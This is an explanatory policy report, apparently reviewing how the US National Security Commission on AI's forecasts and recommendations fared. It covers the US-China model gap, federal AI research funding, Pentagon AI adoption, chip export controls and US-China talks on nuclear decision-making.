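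Chinese models are cheaper than American ones in some cases but not all. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests. But Kimi K3 costs $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on Moonshot's own service, more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models. It is also too large to run on an ordinary computer.

The United States is well ahead in private investment in AI, with $285.9 billion according to Caixin's summary of the Stanford report. It also has 50 models to China's 30, though in industry China is ahead in robots, according to the same summary. The leading Chinese developers' models are widely used, but the House committees say the companies are making heavy losses and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

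The commission's forecast that Chinese firms "may soon eclipse" American ones in reach and sophistication was partly right about reach. Seven years later, it has not come true for sophistication, at least in general models. The companies that extended China's reach were mostly not the ones the commission had expected. Of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, only Alibaba was among the five firms it named in the "national team". Most of the strongest challengers were newer companies that gave their models away and did not need a huge base of consumer data to get started. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, released in November 2025, it saw "growing depth" in the Chinese industry as more companies reached that industry's leading edge.

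The commission's point about state direction has held up better. The House committees report that China's State Council, its cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees were arguing for American countermeasures, so their account of Beijing's motives calls for some caution.

They also argued that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. Their main example was a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. But five months is hardly different from six. The stronger part of their argument is that anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so even if the lag holds steady, the public gets dangerous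 abilities soon after they first appear. Z.ai took the risk seriously enough to hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Has the warning come true?

People who think the commission was right can point to the shrinking American lead. Schmidt put it at a year or two in 2020, and most measures since 2023 have put it at well under a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. The commission warned about the application of AI as well as its development, and American companies now build products on Chinese models. Three years of the forecast remain, and a lead of about half a year could disappear in that time.

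The case against the warning is that the gap stopped closing. R1 was at most about four months behind in January 2025, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind more than a year later. Chinese developers may also depend on the American models they are trying to overtake. American officials and AI companies accuse them of distillation, which means sending a rival's model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. McGuire argues that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, and notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. The accusers have a commercial or political interest in making the charge. If it is true, Chinese developers are using a method that can help them keep up but cannot by itself put them ahead, because it relies on models their rivals have already built.

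The case against the warning is stronger for the development of frontier models, where the measurements fit Schmidt's 2019 description of China as a "fast follower" better than they fit a country about to take the lead. The warning has partly come true for application, because many companies now build on Chinese open models. The commission made a single forecast for research, development and application, but by December 2026 the same country no longer led in all three.

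## The advice on federal funding, military adoption and chips

The commission's warning was conditional, so assessing it requires knowing what the US government changed after 2019. The government put more money into AI research, reorganised military AI and cut China off from much of the world's chip technology. The commission had recommended all three, but the government would probably have done some of this anyway.

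The best evidence of the commission's influence is the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. By September 2020 the commission had made more than 80 recommendations. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020) told Congress which of them were already in the House and Senate versions of the bill. It also identified provisions that the commission had endorsed but not written.

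### Federal research money

In 2019 NSCAI wanted federal AI research funding "multiple times greater than current levels". The White House had requested $973 million for AI research outside defence for fiscal 2020. Federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7% in five years, while tenure-track positions in the field had grown by 118%. The commission feared that universities would train fewer researchers as they lost professors to companies.

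The interim report's best example of underfunding came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which manages 85% of federal funding for academic computer science. In 2018 NSF funded $165 million of core AI research but could not fund another $185 million of proposals that reviewers had rated "competitive" or "highly competitive". Funding both groups would have taken 2.1 times as much money as NSF spent that year, and the same calculation for 2017 gives 2.4 times. These figures are a good argument for roughly doubling NSF's AI budget.

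The commission's targets soon went far beyond that argument. In early 2020 it recommended doubling AI research funding outside defence, according to NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). A year later, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of the final report, called for doubling that funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Peterson (2021) reported that this was well above the levels in the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had just passed. The chapter also proposed budgets for some programmes, including $200 million a year for new research institutes and up to $250 million a year for research teams. It proposed a National Technology Foundation with a budget of $20 billion a year, but AI was only one of its eight fields. These items leave much of the $32 billion unexplained.

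The official spending figures come from NITRD (2026), the federal programme that coordinates computing research. They include spending on programmes that are mainly about AI and the AI portion of spending on other programmes, such as robotics. The table leaves out the Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) and its research agency, DARPA. The 2020 figure is calculated from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, which put the $1.5 billion request for 2021 at 34.4% above the 2020 level.

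| Fiscal year | Federal AI research outside defence | The commission's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, enacted | $1.1 billion | $1 billion (starting point) |
| 2024, actual | $3.1 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $3.3 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026, requested | $2.2 billion | $32 billion |

The 2026 figure is what the White House requested. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration requested $3.9 billion for all of NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion. Actual AI spending in 2026 was therefore probably closer to the 2025 level, which is still only about a tenth of the target.

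By the looser standard of 2019, the government did fairly well. Funding roughly tripled in five years, or about 24% a year, before inflation. But much of the increase went to AI work within programmes mainly about other things. Funding for that work rose from $590 million in the 2021 request to $1.7 billion in 2025, while funding for programmes mainly about AI rose from $912 million to $1.6 billion. The National Institutes of Health account for more than half of the $1.7 billion. Medical research that uses AI may be well worth funding, but it is quite different from the basic AI research that the commission thought was underfunded.

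NSF spent an estimated $549 million on programmes mainly about AI in 2025, more than the $350 million that would have covered every well-rated proposal in 2018. The two figures may not define AI in the same way, and the number of good proposals has presumably grown. The commission also wanted $200 million for additional research institutes each year from 2022 to 2024, but NITRD lists only $118.5 million for all NSF-led institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

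The administration's plans for 2027 protect AI while cutting other science. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall. Scientific American reported that he also promised $5 billion for AI in science, to come out of NSF, NASA and other agencies. Government Executive (2026) found $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department in the 2027 request, some of it for seven supercomputers. But the request would also cut NSF to about $4 billion, which could hurt academic AI research even if programmes with AI in their names survive.

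It is unclear how much of the growth was due to the commission, because the White House had already proposed $1.5 billion for 2021 in February 2020, a month before the commission's first set of detailed recommendations. The clearest sign of influence is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics computing power and data. The commission recommended a pilot in March 2020, the House bill included a task force to plan the resource, and the final act created the task force. Stanford University was campaigning for something similar at the time, so the commission does not deserve all the credit. NSF started a pilot in 2024.

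The commission also claimed more broadly that company spending on AI was "necessary but insufficient" to keep America's advantages. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. That is about 33 times the federal research total for 2025, although private investment also covers non-research spending such as data centres and sales staff. American companies still built the strongest models in the world with federal funding at a tenth of the target, so America's lead until 2026 did not depend on anything close to $32 billion a year of public money.

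Too little public research could still do harm in the longer term. CSIS argues that public research produces early ideas that companies later turn into products, and points out that federal agencies supported machine learning and neural networks for decades before they proved useful. If that is right, the harm would take many years to appear. Universities are already short of equipment. According to a Stanford report quoted by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

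### Military adoption

NSCAI blamed the Pentagon's procedures for its slow use of AI. People in the services, laboratories and intelligence agencies told the commission that technical problems almost never caused the delays. In the commission's example, developers might build an application in two weeks, then wait more than six months for permission to share the data, another six months to a year for permission to run the software on an existing network, and several more months for updates. The application could easily take a year and a half to become useful.

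The Pentagon had designed its purchasing system for ships and aircraft, which it specifies years in advance, but software needs constant revision. Much of its data was unlabelled or stuck on separate networks, and some contracts kept the government from using data at all. Many of the best AI companies were small, far from Washington and not very interested in government work. By one estimate, the department had more than 600 active AI projects, but it struggled to turn successful experiments into permanent programmes with their own budgets.

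The commission's main remedy was stronger leadership from the top. In 2020 it proposed that the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's main AI office, report directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and that a steering committee on new technology include the intelligence agencies. Schmidt and colleagues noted that the House bill adopted both ideas but left the intelligence agencies off the committee. The final act put the center under the deputy secretary, which is about as direct an example of the commission's influence as there is. But in 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a larger digital and AI office, and in August 2025 it placed that office under the official in charge of research and engineering, one level further down.

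The final report set the bigger goal of making the military "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission meant that the military should have shared computing infrastructure, a workforce with basic digital skills, and faster buying and budgeting. It also wanted at least $8 billion a year for defence AI research. NITRD counts about $855 million for the Defense Department and DARPA in 2025, though this probably leaves out classified work.

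The Pentagon's access to AI tools improved sharply, but only in 2025. In July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave military and civilian staff access to Google's Gemini. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not say how many AI workers it had or needed.

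Slow approvals were still a problem in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a new AI strategy. It called for an "AI-first" military and set up a monthly board that can waive internal rules holding projects back. It also told officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. Such a board would be unnecessary if the commission's two-week application could now get through in a reasonable time, although a new secretary has some reason to exaggerate the problems he inherited. The Pentagon reached the deadline with chatbots for nearly everyone, but without the faster procedures the commission had considered most important.

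### Controls on chips and the machines that make them

The commission reasoned that AI programs need powerful hardware, and that making advanced chips takes extremely complex machines. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for about 90% of the industry that builds these machines, so the three governments could limit what Chinese factories made if they acted together. The commission thought AI software, by contrast, was very hard to control because so much of the code was public.

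The commission insisted that export controls on chipmaking machines be multilateral. If the United States acted alone, it expected American firms to lose business and research to move abroad, while China bought similar machines elsewhere. It also suggested pairing the controls with more money for American chip research. The policy already existed, so the commission wrote that the government should "continue" to use export controls. In 2019 the Dutch company ASML was unable to ship China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits.

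In October 2022 the Commerce Department, acting without US allies, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of American equipment for factories making advanced chips. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch licensing rules for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines followed in September. Chinese buyers therefore had most of a year to stock up. They kept buying afterwards, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The delay supports the commission's argument for acting together, though American pressure may have persuaded the Japanese and Dutch governments to act.

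Washington tightened the equipment rules again in December 2024, but it has been much less consistent about finished chips. The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls on finished chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of the smuggling. Chips are much easier to hide than EUV machines, which are the size of a bus and need engineers from their maker to install and maintain them. The commission was right to see the machines as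 the better target for controls.

The final report set a goal for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. Chipmakers name each generation after a size in nanometres, and the recent ones, from oldest to newest, are 7, 5, 3 and 2. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by 2023. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights examined a newer Huawei chip and placed SMIC's latest process between 7 and 5. Taiwan's TSMC started large-scale production at 2 nanometres around the same time, so the gap at the end of 2025 was more than two generations.

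But TSMC is Taiwanese, and the commission also wanted leading factories on American soil. In early 2025 the most advanced chips TSMC made in Arizona were of the 5-nanometre generation, only one generation ahead of SMIC's. Later that year Intel began producing chips in Arizona that were roughly comparable to the 2-nanometre generation. So the United States and its partners met the target together, but the United States alone met it only recently, and only through Intel.

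In its 2019 report, the commission passed on a warning from industry and academic leaders that blocking American technology "could accelerate China's indigenous development", but it recommended equipment controls anyway. There is evidence for the warning. In 2024 China created a third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

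China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the 2022 export controls. The commission reported in 2019 that a Chinese state fund was investing over $100 billion in the industry over a decade. The controls probably did speed up this effort, mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese machines they would once have rejected. But they also made the task much harder. SMIC was still short of the 5-nanometre generation more than three years after the controls began, so they have so far hindered the effort more than they have helped it. That judgment will need revising if a Chinese EUV machine goes into regular production.

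The commission's influence on the controls is hard to establish. Its final report asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China advanced chip-printing machines, and the three countries later did something similar. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security at the White House from 2021 until a few months before the October 2022 rules. He could plausibly have brought the commission's ideas with him, but American officials were pressing the Dutch before the commission had published anything. The commission's role in subsidies is clearer. Schmidt and colleagues wrote that the commission "strongly supports" the CHIPS for America Act, which it did not originate and which was the basis for $39 billion in factory grants that Congress funded in 2022.

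### Talks with China

In 2019 the commission was considering a ban on AI-authorised nuclear launches. It doubted that anyone could verify such a ban, but thought a shared understanding might still be worth having. In its final report, the commission went further and recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask China and Russia to do the same.

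In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is very close to what the commission had in mind, which also lacked any means of verification. Russia did not take part. Neither government had to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to give a machine that authority. The promise is mainly useful as a starting point for harder talks.

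Those talks have been slow. American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments agreed to a regular dialogue only in September 2026, when Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would cover far more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that the agreement was missing from the written statements, so the 2024 promise remains firmer.

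The commission deserves credit for proposing the nuclear agreement five years before it was reached. Its proposal may not have helped bring the agreement about, because arms control specialists had been discussing the same idea for years.
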